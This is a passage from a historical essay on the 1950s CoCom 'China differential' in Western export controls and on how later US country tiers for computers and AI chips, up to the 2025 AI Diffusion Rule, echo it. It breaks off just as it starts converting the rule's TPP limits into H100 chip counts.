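# The CoCom "China differential" as a precedent for country tiers in AI chip export controls

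## Why China was controlled more strictly than the Soviet Union, 1949 to 1957

An export control is a government rule that bans certain goods from leaving the country or requires a license to export them. Weapons are the simple case, and most of the argument has always been over dual-use goods, which are civilian products such as machine tools, jet engines or computers that an army can also use. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies agreed on their controls on communist countries in an informal body in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Between 1952 and 1957 they refused to sell China many goods that they were willing to sell to the Soviet Union. This gap became known as the China differential. Analysts have returned to it because the United States has again been sorting countries into groups, this time for access to AI chips.

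China faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union mostly because of the Korean War, even though the Soviet Union was the stronger military power, had an atomic bomb, and could pass on to China much of what it bought.

### How CoCom worked

*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter written in 1979 for a report on East-West trade, describes CoCom as something close to a gentlemen's agreement, possibly an unwritten one. There was no treaty, members had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions, and the committee had no power to enforce them. Each government wrote the agreed lists into its own licensing rules and enforced them on its own exporters. The committee opened on January 1, 1950 with seven members (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the three Benelux countries) and had fifteen by 1953, including Canada, West Germany and Japan.

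CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and nearly all the disputes were over the industrial list, which had three grades. Members agreed not to sell anything on International List I. They could sell List II goods up to a quota. List III was a watch list, and members could sell goods on it if they monitored the end use and reported the sale. Decisions had to be unanimous. A government that wanted to make a single sale of an embargoed item had to ask the committee for an exception, and under the ordinary procedure one objection could block it.

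At first, American aid did much to keep Western Europe in the embargo. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, though presidents always found grounds to continue it. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the US aid it received.

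The China differential, strictly defined, was the set of goods that members embargoed to China but not to the Soviet bloc. For China, members embargoed all three grades of the industrial list, plus further goods on a China Special List. Many of the goods in the differential were ordinary. The examples below come from two CIA documents, *Part B Individual Items on CHINCOM Differential Trade Control Lists* and *Index to International China Embargo List*.

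| Where the item stood | Sale to the Soviet bloc | Sale to China | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| List I | Embargo | Embargo | Equipment for making antibiotics |
| List II | Quota | Embargo | Forging hammers, small icebreakers, large electric motors |
| List III | Allowed, with reporting | Embargo | Crude petroleum, railway flat cars, copper products |
| China Special List | No CoCom control | Embargo | Railway rails, tin, zinc |

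Only the last three rows belong to the differential.

The United States, acting alone, banned all exports to China, strategic or not, from December 1950 until 1971. *East-West Trade Trends*, a Foreign Operations Administration report to Congress of May 1954, distinguishes this total embargo from that of the allies, who embargoed only strategic goods, though on a list "much more sweeping" than the one for the European bloc.

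### The reversal of 1950

Washington had started with nearly the opposite policy. In early 1949 President Truman approved NSC 41, the National Security Council's paper on trade with China. According to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, the council mainly wanted to keep China from becoming an adjunct of Soviet power, and it recommended only a small category of controls. It had four reasons for avoiding severe controls. Allies were unlikely to join, and the controls could not work without Britain. Pressure might rally the Chinese public behind the new government. Cutting Japan off from China would make Japan more dependent on the United States. Most importantly, harsh controls would leave little to negotiate with and would drive China toward the Soviet Union.

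Truman called the paper out of date in September 1949, according to Acheson (1949), *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation With President Truman*. In practice, the State Department came to use NSC 48/2, a later and vaguer statement. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup) to the Executive Secretary*, noted that its wording had been flexible enough to cover both permissive controls and the "virtual embargo" that followed.

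The Korean War brought on that second phase. According to Huang's *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*, the State Department told two oil companies on June 29, 1950, days after the fighting began, to stop shipping petroleum products to China. On July 20 the Commerce Department revoked the licenses for multipurpose capital goods. In December, after Chinese troops had entered the war, the US government required licenses for all exports to China and almost never granted them. It also froze Chinese assets and banned imports from China. In May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended that all members embargo military materials to China.

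The case for treating China more harshly than its patron, the Soviet Union, was based on conduct. China was fighting UN forces, and the Soviet Union officially was not. The National Security Council wrote in a 1953 policy paper, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that economic defense policy toward China differed "since Communist China is a military aggressor." The Council did not claim in that line that a given lathe was more dangerous in Chinese hands than in Soviet ones.

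### CHINCOM and the agreement with Japan

Some accounts date the differential from January 1952, when, according to Gray, CoCom's members raised their controls on China above those on the Soviet Union. Others date it from September, when the members set up the China Committee, CHINCOM, to run the China controls. January is probably the better date for the start of the gap. *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (CIA, 1957) cites a CoCom document of June 10, 1952 for the procedure on exceptions to the China Special List, which suggests that the list was in use before CHINCOM existed.

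CHINCOM was a compromise. In July 1952, the United States was preparing to propose a second structure for Asia. *Memorandum by the Deputy Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs* (McClurkin, 1952) set out the plan ahead of a five-power meeting in Washington. Ministers would sit in a Far East Consultative Group with a Far East CoCom beneath it, and the existing bodies would become their European counterparts. Britain wanted Japan to join the existing structure instead, and reported that France and Canada agreed. All three resisted the American plan that August, and the result was a China committee within CoCom that included Japan.

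The United States then got Japan to accept stricter controls than it had been able to get from the Europeans, in a secret understanding that the two governments initialed on September 5, 1952. Acheson (1952), in *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that Japan would embargo exports to China of everything on any international control list, everything on the US security lists that the international lists left out, and other goods to be agreed between the two governments. That made Japan's controls stricter than those of any country except the United States, Canada, Nationalist China and South Korea.

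Even this disappointed the Defense Department, which wanted Japan to keep all the controls it had operated under American occupation. State Department officials thought that was hopeless. In the department's *Notes of the Secretary of State's Staff Meeting*, the acting secretary, David Bruce, calls the talks a great success because Japan had accepted a far longer list than any European ally. A colleague named Martin warned that once Japan joined CoCom, it would see how much less the Europeans had agreed to.

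Japan and the United States bargained over the further goods item by item. McClurkin (1953), in another *Memorandum by the Deputy Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs*, reported that American officials had submitted 400 items and the Japanese had accepted about 280 without question. By August 1953 Japan was asking to be released from the agreement. Johnson (1953), in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, counted more than 400 items that Japan had to control beyond those the Paris committee considered strategic. President Eisenhower was sympathetic and thought trade with China in nonstrategic goods was indispensable to Japan's livelihood. But the Defense and Commerce departments would not commit to letting the agreement lapse, and the United States offered Japan some adjustments. It is hard to read this episode as a shared assessment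 of risk, because Japan had been occupied until a few months before it signed and accepted terms that Britain and France would not have considered.

### How the gap widened in 1954

The Korean armistice of July 1953 weakened the original reason for the differential, and American officials looked for others. They were already prepared to tell the allies that trade controls had been among the main reasons China sought an armistice. The State Department's record of a National Security Council meeting that June describes this as "our conviction". In March 1954 the council's Planning Board proposed the longer-term purpose of delaying China's industrialization through economic restrictions, in a paper that the State Department published as *United States and Free World Controls Over Transactions with Communist China*. The paper added that policy should also aim to impair relations between China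 and the Soviet Union. The board's majority conceded that there were "no compelling arguments either for or against" relaxing the purely American controls on economic grounds, but wanted to keep the full embargo because they expected the allied controls to weaken without it. The Commerce Department dissented. It expected the allies to press for more trade whatever the United States did, and proposed reducing American controls to the CHINCOM level.

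The gap grew sharply in August 1954 because CoCom reviewed and reduced its controls on the Soviet bloc but left the China list unchanged. One estimate in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, compiled from national lists and private interviews, is that the Soviet-bloc embargo list fell from 265 items in March to 170 in August. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)*, attributed "a large increase" in the differential to this review.

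The index to the China embargo list shows that the list drew on the China Special List, the revised CoCom lists, and the old CoCom lists as they stood on August 15, 1954. Goods that members had just released to the Soviet Union therefore remained under embargo to China. Power-driven can-making machinery, for example, had been on the old watch list for the Soviet bloc and does not appear in the revised one, but China still could not buy it.

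### Leaks, exceptions and the cost to China

The differential could stop a purchase only if China had no other source, and the Soviet Union could buy most of these goods legally. CIA analysts reviewed the differential item by item and identified the goods that were economically important and hard for China to get, whether because evasion was expensive, the whole bloc was short of them, or Western quotas limited the bloc's own supply. They set aside many others that China was already getting from the rest of the bloc or by transshipment from the West. They rated roughly a hundred more as least important, and Japan had asked for the removal of many of those. In August 1955, a French official told an American counterpart that the disparity was ineffective and that France wanted it ended, according to a cable in the State Department's papers.

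According to the CIA, the pressure inside CHINCOM to relax the China controls came mainly from Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, and commercial interests drove much of it. These four countries, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected on principle, arguing that the same criteria should apply to China and the European bloc.

While the argument went on, member governments used the exceptions. According to Kalijarvi's figures, they put through $3 million of embargoed goods as CHINCOM exceptions in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. The stricter exception procedure required a government to consult the other members first and justify the sale. The looser one, which covered the China Special List and a few watch-list items, required only that it tell them afterward, and governments relied on it in the second half of 1956. CHINCOM countries recorded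 $202 million in sales to China that year. If all the excepted goods shipped within the year, they made up close to two-fifths of the total.

In an estimate dated June 17, 1957, the CIA put the differential's cost to China at about $35 million a year. This was the amount China would save if every member except the United States relaxed its China controls to the level applied to the Soviet bloc. Part of the saving would come from transport, because Western ships could then carry goods, chiefly crude petroleum, that China had been importing by more expensive overland routes. The rest would come from lower prices. China was paying a premium for clandestine purchases and, as a form of counter-pressure, had chosen to buy rubber in more expensive markets outside CHINCOM's control.

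The same paper's top figure is $190 million a year, but that includes the effects of three further steps: an end to the shipping controls on refined petroleum ($30 million), an American move from total embargo to the Soviet-bloc level of control ($75 million), and a Chinese decision to drop its own restrictions on trade with Japan ($50 million). The differential alone accounts for $35 million, less than a tenth of China's recorded imports from the non-communist world in 1956. This is an estimate of extra cost and does not cover goods that the controls may have kept out altogether. The analysts thought there were few such goods, and expected that levelling the controls would do little to help China get goods it could not already obtain by transshipment.

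### The end of the differential in 1957

The Joint Chiefs of Staff still thought the differential was worth keeping. In a memorandum of June 13, 1957, which Gray summarizes, they complained that the allies were presenting a question of collective security as a commercial one. They feared that concessions on China would lead to concessions on the Soviet Union, and that trade would spread communist influence to Japan. They said the differential was meant to slow China's industrial growth and its capacity to turn that growth into military action. There was also a diplomatic argument for keeping it, since a 1956 intelligence estimate had warned that ending the differential would hurt American prestige in South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines.

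Britain thought it farcical to bar from China goods that could go to Russia, the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Trade with China* (1957). The two sides were partly arguing about different things. If the Soviet Union could resell the goods, a separate list for China slowed Chinese industry only by adding the expense of an indirect route, and the Joint Chiefs' memorandum, as Gray reports it, contains no answer to that objection. The Chiefs' fear that the Soviet controls would loosen was a better argument, but Britain was proposing to keep those controls.

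Negotiations in CHINCOM opened on May 7, 1957. France proposed a plan that would have ended the differential within six months to a year. The United States offered to lift controls on many items in return for tighter control of the rest. Neither proposal won unanimous support. A small group of other delegations proposed a compromise on May 21, and the United States and a majority of members backed it two days later. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it.

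On May 30, the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would from then on use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates, goods embargoed to both would stay embargoed, while those embargoed only to China would move to the quota list or the watch list, or be freed from control. Exporters could immediately get licenses to sell China anything that needed no license for the Soviet bloc, but the quotas had to wait for talks in Paris. Asked whether the other countries would follow, Lloyd said that they had been waiting to hear from Britain and that most of them probably would.

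The National Security Council reviewed the China controls on September 12, 1957, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 336th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Clarence Randall, who chaired the Council on Foreign Economic Policy, reported that multilateral controls on trade with China had disappeared, though he must have meant only the special controls that made up the differential. The National Security Council kept the American embargo and decided not to sanction allies for their past actions. It also resolved to seek some remnant of the differential through bilateral talks, though Randall called the likely results "largely a pious hope."

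### Did it push China toward Moscow?

Huang quotes President Eisenhower warning the cabinet against steps that would force communist countries to depend on Moscow, and describing trade as a way to pull their interests toward the West. Most of the cabinet disagreed. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and others argued that maximum pressure would make China a heavier burden on the Soviet Union and so help to split the two. Both sides expected the controls to make China more dependent on the Soviet Union, but they disagreed about the consequences.

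China did become dependent on trade with communist countries. According to CIA figures cited by Gray, the non-communist share of its trade fell from 71 percent in 1950 to 26 percent in 1954. The evidence suggests that the differential added something to this dependence, but probably not a great deal. The Soviet Union already accounted for 54.8 percent of China's trade in 1952, the year the differential began, according to figures from the historian Shu Guang Zhang that Gray also cites. By then, the American embargo had cut US trade with China from $191 million to $25 million a year, and China's leaders had chosen for their own reasons to lean toward Moscow. China's trade with the non-communist world grew from $621 million in 1954 to nearly $1 billion in 1956, while the differential was at its widest. The CIA did not expect removing the differential to redirect much Chinese trade.

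There is some evidence for Dulles's theory too. Stalin worried about the burden of building up China and urged Beijing to plan for 15 percent growth instead of 20. Moscow delayed military orders, asked for payment in dollars, and vetoed help for an aluminum plant in Guizhou and a steel plant in Wuhan. In October 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai told colleagues to get rid of the illusion that they could rely on Soviet aid. But these quarrels were over Soviet terms and deliveries. To attribute them to the differential, one would have to show that China depended more on Moscow because of the particular goods the differential covered, and many of those goods were reaching China anyway.

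Dulles did not use the argument at the September 1957 meeting. Randall said that the American embargo was giving China's future trade to the Soviet Union, and the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, largely agreed. Dulles answered that Japan, Taiwan, the Philippines and Southeast Asia might become shaky if Washington eased its own controls. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China in July 1960, three years after the allies had reduced their controls on trade with China to the level they applied to the Soviet Union.

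## From stricter to easier treatment of China, 1957 to 1994

After 1957 CoCom's members applied the same lists to China and the Soviet bloc, which left CHINCOM with little to do. They dropped the China Special List in 1958 but kept the committee until January 1972, when they abolished it on a Japanese proposal, according to Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, a history based on Japanese, American, Chinese, British and French archives. Accounts that place CHINCOM's end in the late 1950s refer to the end of its work rather than its formal abolition. By 1972 CoCom was again treating China more strictly than the Soviet Union, though over a much smaller range of goods.

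### The second differential

CoCom revised its controls in 1968. From 1969, its members simplified the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union and stopped licensing them for China. Gong writes that the aim was to hinder China's nuclear weapons tests. This aim was narrower than slowing Chinese industry in general, and the new list was short enough to fit it.

The allies disagreed about whether computers should stay on the list. At the 1968 review, the American delegation argued that computers could improve the yield of Chinese warheads and the accuracy of Chinese missiles, and that no CoCom-controlled computer should go to China. Japan had already told the State Department that it would not accept tighter computer controls on China. Britain proposed lifting controls on computers that were not meant for weapons or space work, since communist countries also needed them for population censuses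 and geological prospecting. The American delegate refused. In 1972, a Japanese firm suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei take computers to Beijing as souvenirs. Tanaka's government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval, because the differential ruled out even the less sophisticated models.

President Nixon lifted the American embargo in 1971, and in March 1972 the State Department concluded that the differential hurt US companies more than their rivals. CoCom's limits were technical, and the United States led in computers, avionics and communications equipment, so the best American products exceeded the limits while less advanced European and Japanese ones could fall below them. Nixon accepted the State Department's advice to abolish the differential, despite the Pentagon's resistance. *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Packard)* records an earlier complaint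 to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, about a report to the president on trade with China. The report listed equal footing with the Soviet Union as the agreed long-term goal, and Packard wrote that the Defense Department had specifically not agreed to it.

Nixon made two decisions on computers in March 1974. The first, in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 246* (1974), kept the rule that a buyer must disclose who would use a controlled product and for what, and applied it to China. The second, a week later in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), ended the difference between American limits on computer sales to China and to the Soviet Union, according to Gong. CoCom moved more slowly. By March 1975 its members had taken 41 of the 42 items off the differential, leaving only computers.

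### The B-7700 and the Cyber 172

President Ford, and President Carter early in his term, applied the same restrictions to China as to the Soviet Union, which officials called an even-handed policy. Ford wanted to preserve détente, and Moscow was already angry that Congress had restricted its credits and denied it normal tariff treatment. Within a few months in 1975, Washington received two applications to sell large computers to China. Officials refused one and eventually approved the other.

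In February 1975 the American firm Burroughs proposed to sell a B-7700 computer to a Chinese state trading company, arguing that the machine was no more capable than computers already sold to the Soviet Union. The State Department objected, and in September a review board of the secretaries of commerce, state and defense rejected the sale because the computer was too sophisticated. When Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping complained that December, Kissinger answered that the United States would not sell a computer capable of ten million operations a second to China or the Soviet Union.

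Another American firm, Control Data Corporation (CDC), made the Cyber 172. CDC's French subsidiary, working with a French geophysical company, had signed a $6.7 million contract to supply one to China for offshore oil exploration, after competing with CDC's Canadian subsidiary for the order. CDC applied for an American license in May 1975. Gong describes the machine as just as sophisticated as the B-7700, but this time officials left the application pending instead of refusing it.

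The cases differed in end use. China wanted the B-7700 for a wide range of work, including hydraulic engineering and metallurgy, and American officials would have required strict on-site checks against military use, which China would not accept. The Cyber 172 was only for processing seismic data, so officials could accept much less checking.

It took over a year to settle how much less to require of China than of Soviet buyers. The State Department dropped some of the procedures it used for Soviet sales and agreed to accept a letter from the Chinese trading company in place of a formal end-user statement. In March 1976 the Commerce Department set tougher terms than CDC had expected, including a restriction, lasting at least three years, on how the seismic center could use the machine. China was certain to refuse. Two months later CDC proposed a technical service agreement under which a CDC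 technician would work at the site for eighteen months and might visit afterward. The Chinese side agreed in principle, though it did not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer. The arrangement gave American officials some of the benefit of an inspector on terms China could accept.

The Commerce Department approved the sale on October 20, 1976, and the American delegate in Paris withdrew the US objection to France's exception request. Politics probably affected the timing. France had been pressing for a decision for a year, and Mao Zedong had died the month before. Senior American officials called the approval a gesture of support for the new Chinese leadership. The Cyber 172 was not delivered until September 1979, when it was still far larger than any computer China had bought from a capitalist company.

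The two cases also show that the even-handed policy was applied loosely. The performance limit Kissinger described was the same for both countries, but the State Department had already accepted weaker safeguards from China than it demanded from the Soviet Union.

### From equal treatment to preference, 1979 to 1981

Published accounts date the start of China's preferential treatment to 1980, 1981 or 1985. CoCom's members agreed in principle to favor China in the spring of 1980. The United States raised the technical limits in its own rules in 1981 and again in 1983. CoCom changed its procedure for handling Chinese cases last, in 1985 by most accounts.

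American policy had begun to shift before any of these dates. In February 1979, a month after the United States and China established diplomatic relations, the State Department decided that allies considering sensitive sales to China should raise them privately with Washington at the highest political level and avoid discussing special arrangements for China in CoCom or NATO. Equal treatment remained the public position. In August, Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that the United States would ease controls on several kinds of advanced technology. In October, the Defense Department revised its internal guidelines so that officials would review Chinese applications separately from Soviet ones and judge each by its likely effect on the military balance, which meant that a computer the Pentagon would refuse to the Soviet Union could now go to China.

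The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, two months after the Pentagon changed its guidelines. The invasion came too late to have started the preference for China, but it does explain why the allies accepted it. The United States put a proposal to CoCom in March 1980. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had favored modeling the arrangement on a special exception procedure that CoCom adopted for Poland in 1957, because that procedure kept case-by-case review. Norway and the Netherlands endorsed the American proposal at a meeting on April 15. The French delegate wanted more discussion, and meanwhile asked the United States to release three French sales to China that it had been holding up. Over the following weeks France agreed, Japan asked for careful safeguards, and Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other country should get the same terms.

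The gap also widened because CoCom became stricter toward the Soviet Union. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, describe a "no exceptions" policy, under which CoCom's members agreed not to propose individual exceptions for the Soviet Union while it occupied Afghanistan. Even if nothing had changed for China, requests for exceptions for exports to China would have had a chance of approval that Soviet ones lacked.

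### Country Group V and the green line

American export rules sorted countries into lettered groups, each with its own level of restriction. China moved through four of these groups in little more than a decade. Two legal studies, Nimmo's *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1984) and Lee's *The 1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (1985), trace these moves.

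| Period | China's group | Others in the group | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the end of the embargo in 1971 | Z | Cuba, North Korea, North Vietnam | Embargo |
| From shortly after 1971 | Y | Soviet Union and most of its allies | Restricted, with case-by-case licensing |
| From April 1980 | P | None | Some preference, with much the same review |
| From November 1983 | V | Western Europe, Japan, Australia, India and others | Routine approval for many goods, with security review kept |

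In Lee's view, the move to Group P was largely symbolic at first because Chinese applications still went through the system used for Soviet ones. In 1981 President Reagan decided that China could buy technology twice as advanced as what the United States had approved for the Soviet Union before the invasion. Under this "two-times" rule, several agencies still reviewed even sales below the threshold, and Nimmo reports that American firms lost orders to European and Japanese competitors while they waited. *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, a later study by a select committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, nonetheless dates to 1981 the point when the United States and CoCom began giving China better technology than the Soviet Union could get.

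The 1983 reform was meant to fix the delays. It centered on the green line, a technical level for each kind of product below which approval would be nearly automatic. *Suggested Administrative Improvements*, an American government paper preserved in CIA files, describes a version in which the Commerce Department would publish a green line for each item on its control list and a higher red line above which officials would lean toward refusal.

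The rules that took effect in November 1983 created three zones. The Commerce Department could approve goods in the green zone by itself, within ten days, and its officials expected about 75 percent of Chinese applications to fall in that zone. The Defense Department and other agencies reviewed sales in the intermediate zone case by case, but officials would approve them unless they saw a clear threat to American security. The red zone covered technology that the United States would not normally share even with its closest allies, and the government kept that list secret.

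Officials rated computers by how fast they processed data. Before the reform, a computer rated as low as 32 megabits per second needed a long interagency review. Under the new rules, most mainframes of up to 155 megabits per second qualified for quick approval. Officials also cut the technical parameters they checked from fourteen to five. Nearly every 16-bit microcomputer on the market now qualified, although most of them had usually been refused under the old reviews.

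Officials had previously asked whether each sale would add significantly to China's military potential. After 1983, according to Lee, they instead asked whether there was a significant risk that China would divert the goods to a country hostile to the United States, such as North Korea. The allies had a similar worry in the 1950s, when they feared that the Soviet Union would pass goods to China. The new rules allowed sales even to Chinese military users, but singled out some areas for longer review or refusal, including nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, electronic and anti-submarine warfare, and intelligence gathering.

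China was still not on equal terms with the rest of Group V. Exporters could send most other members shipments worth up to $1,000 of many strategic goods without applying for a license, but for China the limit on the same goods was zero. Even so, moving China to Group V had a large effect on approvals. In the first quarter of 1984 the Commerce Department approved 1,163 applications to export technology to China, worth $315 million, up from 555 worth $61 million a year earlier. These figures count licenses, not deliveries, so some of the sales may never have gone through.

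### The bottleneck in Paris

Nearly all of these sales still needed CoCom's approval. The under secretary of commerce for international trade warned about the delays in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Technology Transfer Policy Towards the People's Republic of China* (1983), a secret memorandum written days before the new rules came out. His department could clear a green-zone sale in ten days, but CoCom could then take 60 to 90 days or longer, and more than 400 Chinese cases were already waiting in Paris. He thought the American caseload for China might rise from 890 in 1983 to 4,000 in 1984, and that the system could become "dysfunctional" within months. Premier Zhao Ziyang had told the commerce secretary in May that China did not want to be a small P inside a big V, meaning that it did not want to be moved to the less restricted country group V but still be treated as if it were in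 group P.

The under secretary had assumed that the allies were holding back for commercial reasons or fear of antagonizing Moscow. A French official whom he consulted in Paris gave him other reasons. The official did not know what kind of power China would be in five, ten or fifteen years, and did not understand what the United States was trying to achieve. China's electronics ministry had recently given the French a list of several hundred supposedly civilian telecommunications products that had clear military relevance. The official also said that a separate fast track for China might slow down everyone else's cases, and that if so much technology was safe to sell to China, perhaps much of it was safe to sell to the Soviet Union too. According to Gray, West Germany worried that the new policy would undermine the principle of treating all communist countries equally.

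The last French point was the hardest to answer. The United States justified the preference by who the buyer was, but CoCom's lists restricted products mostly for what they could do. Members who accepted a higher limit for China had to explain why the lower limit for the Soviet Union was still a sensible measure of danger.

American officials tried to speed things up by adding staff and equipment in Paris and sending couriers three times a week instead of once. The under secretary went further and proposed that CoCom adopt a green list of its own and let each government license the goods on it at its own discretion. Chinese cases continued to dominate the American workload, making up 95 percent of US license applications to CoCom in 1985, by Gray's figures. According to Nimmo, the United States had submitted more Chinese cases in the two years before the reform than all the other members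 combined.

The "old PRC greenline" also served as a benchmark for deciding which American controls on exports to other countries were worth keeping. In a public debate in Washington, *U.S. Export Policy and National Security* (Heinz and Bryen, 1987), Senator John Heinz estimated that about $80 billion of American exports in 1985 had been subject to controls, and that some 70 percent of this involved technology below the line. He wanted to end individual licensing for such goods when they went to CoCom countries. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of technology security, objected that Washington would lose track of who had the goods, and that the allies could not take over the job because they had too few licensing officials, with six in Norway and ten in Japan.

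### Tiananmen and the end of CoCom

The Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 stopped CoCom from expanding its preferential treatment of China. The United States suspended arms trade and military exchanges on June 5, according to *China*, the Congressional Research Service's list of American sanctions. CoCom's members responded more mildly. The Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives found that they left China's existing advantages in place but did not free any more items specifically for China.

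China still gained when CoCom loosened controls for all the countries it restricted. As communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, CoCom dropped 30 items from its industrial list in June 1990, eased controls on 12 more, and agreed to replace the list with a shorter "core list". The Soviet Union benefited too, which reduced China's advantage over it in some areas.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, the United States proposed to end China's advantage by giving the former Soviet republics better terms than China had, without tightening any control on China. The FCO Hong Kong Department (1992), the part of the British foreign ministry responsible for the colony, objected that the motive was political and that CoCom should decide on strategic grounds. It expected the Americans to cite China's record on weapons proliferation and to point out that they were not taking anything away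 from China.

Britain also had its own interest in looser controls on China, because Hong Kong was due to pass to China in 1997. British officials expected other CoCom members to start treating Hong Kong as part of China when they licensed exports, so looser controls on China would do Hong Kong less harm. But they advised against insisting on this if no other member supported Britain. That June CoCom agreed to set up a forum with the former Soviet and East European states, where the members discussed giving reforming countries access to more advanced goods.

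CoCom closed before a new ranking of countries could settle. In November 1993 its members accepted an American proposal to replace it, and it ended on March 31, 1994, when China and Russia were both still controlled destinations. The members kept using its lists, each at its own discretion, until the Wassenaar Arrangement took effect in September 1996.

Wassenaar had 33 members, including Russia, and a control list close to CoCom's last one. Members could not veto each other's sales and did not submit them for approval in advance. They reported the licenses they had granted or refused, and were supposed to consult before selling a sensitive item to a buyer that another member had turned down. They agreed only verbally that the countries of concern were Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya. China was neither a member nor a target, so each government decided for itself how to treat it.

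## US country tiers for computers and AI chips, 1995 to 2026

In October 1995, after CoCom had closed, President Clinton announced four US country tiers for exports of high-performance computers, which took effect in January 1996. GAO's *Export Controls*, 1998 testimony by Congress's audit office, describes each successive tier as a higher level of concern to American security. Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Most computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS no longer needed a license, up from a previous limit of 1,500.

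Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, and buyers there needed no license for computers of any speed. Tier 2 included South Korea and most of Latin America and Africa, where buyers needed a license above 10,000 MTOPS. China and Russia were both in tier 3, under the same limits, along with India, Pakistan and most of the Middle East. Civilian users in tier 3 needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS, while military users and anyone suspected of weapons proliferation needed one above 2,000. Tier 4 was close to an embargo and covered Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

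These limits did not last long because ordinary computers kept exceeding them. GAO counted four revisions between 1993 and February 2000 in testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). The sixth revision, announced in January 2001, merged tier 2 into tier 1 and let exporters send computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS to tier 3 without a license, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

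GAO's *Export Controls*, a December 2000 report with the same title as the earlier testimony, called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines. A buyer could get past the limit for countries of concern, then 28,000 MTOPS, by linking many slower computers that needed no license, and raising the limit could not fix this. AI chips present the same problem because developers use them by the thousand.

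### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces controls on dual-use exports, began requiring licenses to send advanced AI chips to China. It also controlled the machines used to make such chips. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS acted because it expected China to use the chips to modernize its military, design and test weapons, and run mass surveillance.

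A year later BIS extended the license requirement to more countries, drawn from three lists in the export rules known as country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* (2023) reports that BIS chose these countries because they posed potential security and diversion risks. Group D:5 consists of countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The other two groups include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as some close partners that BIS exempted.

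From October 2023 BIS also required a license to supply chips to a company anywhere in the world if the company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the controls simply by ordering chips through a subsidiary in a country to which they could be exported without a license.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

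The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from a few countries, while the new rule was meant to control large numbers of chips going to any country. It required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide, but relaxed the requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

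| Tier | Members | License policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No license for local companies that certified how they would use the chips; other applications normally approved |
| 2 | Everywhere else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | Normally approved up to a national cap, then refused |
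| 3 | Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Normally refused |

BIS said tier 1 countries needed government measures against diversion and an AI industry likely to serve the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the eighteen tier 1 countries as America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence group, countries with key roles in the AI supply chain, and close NATO allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in tier 1, and Poland and Portugal, both in NATO, were in tier 2.

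The headquarters test also applied here. BIS treated a Chinese-owned data center in Brazil as a tier 3 buyer. An Indian-owned data center in Germany could not use the tier 1 license exemption, but BIS would normally have approved its license application.

### Converting the limits into chips

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The control covered data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as those with a lower TPP if their performance per unit of area was high enough.

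AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, gives the two main limits for tier 2. The cap for each country was 790,000,000 TPP, and the exception for small orders went up to 26,900,000 TPP. In H100s:

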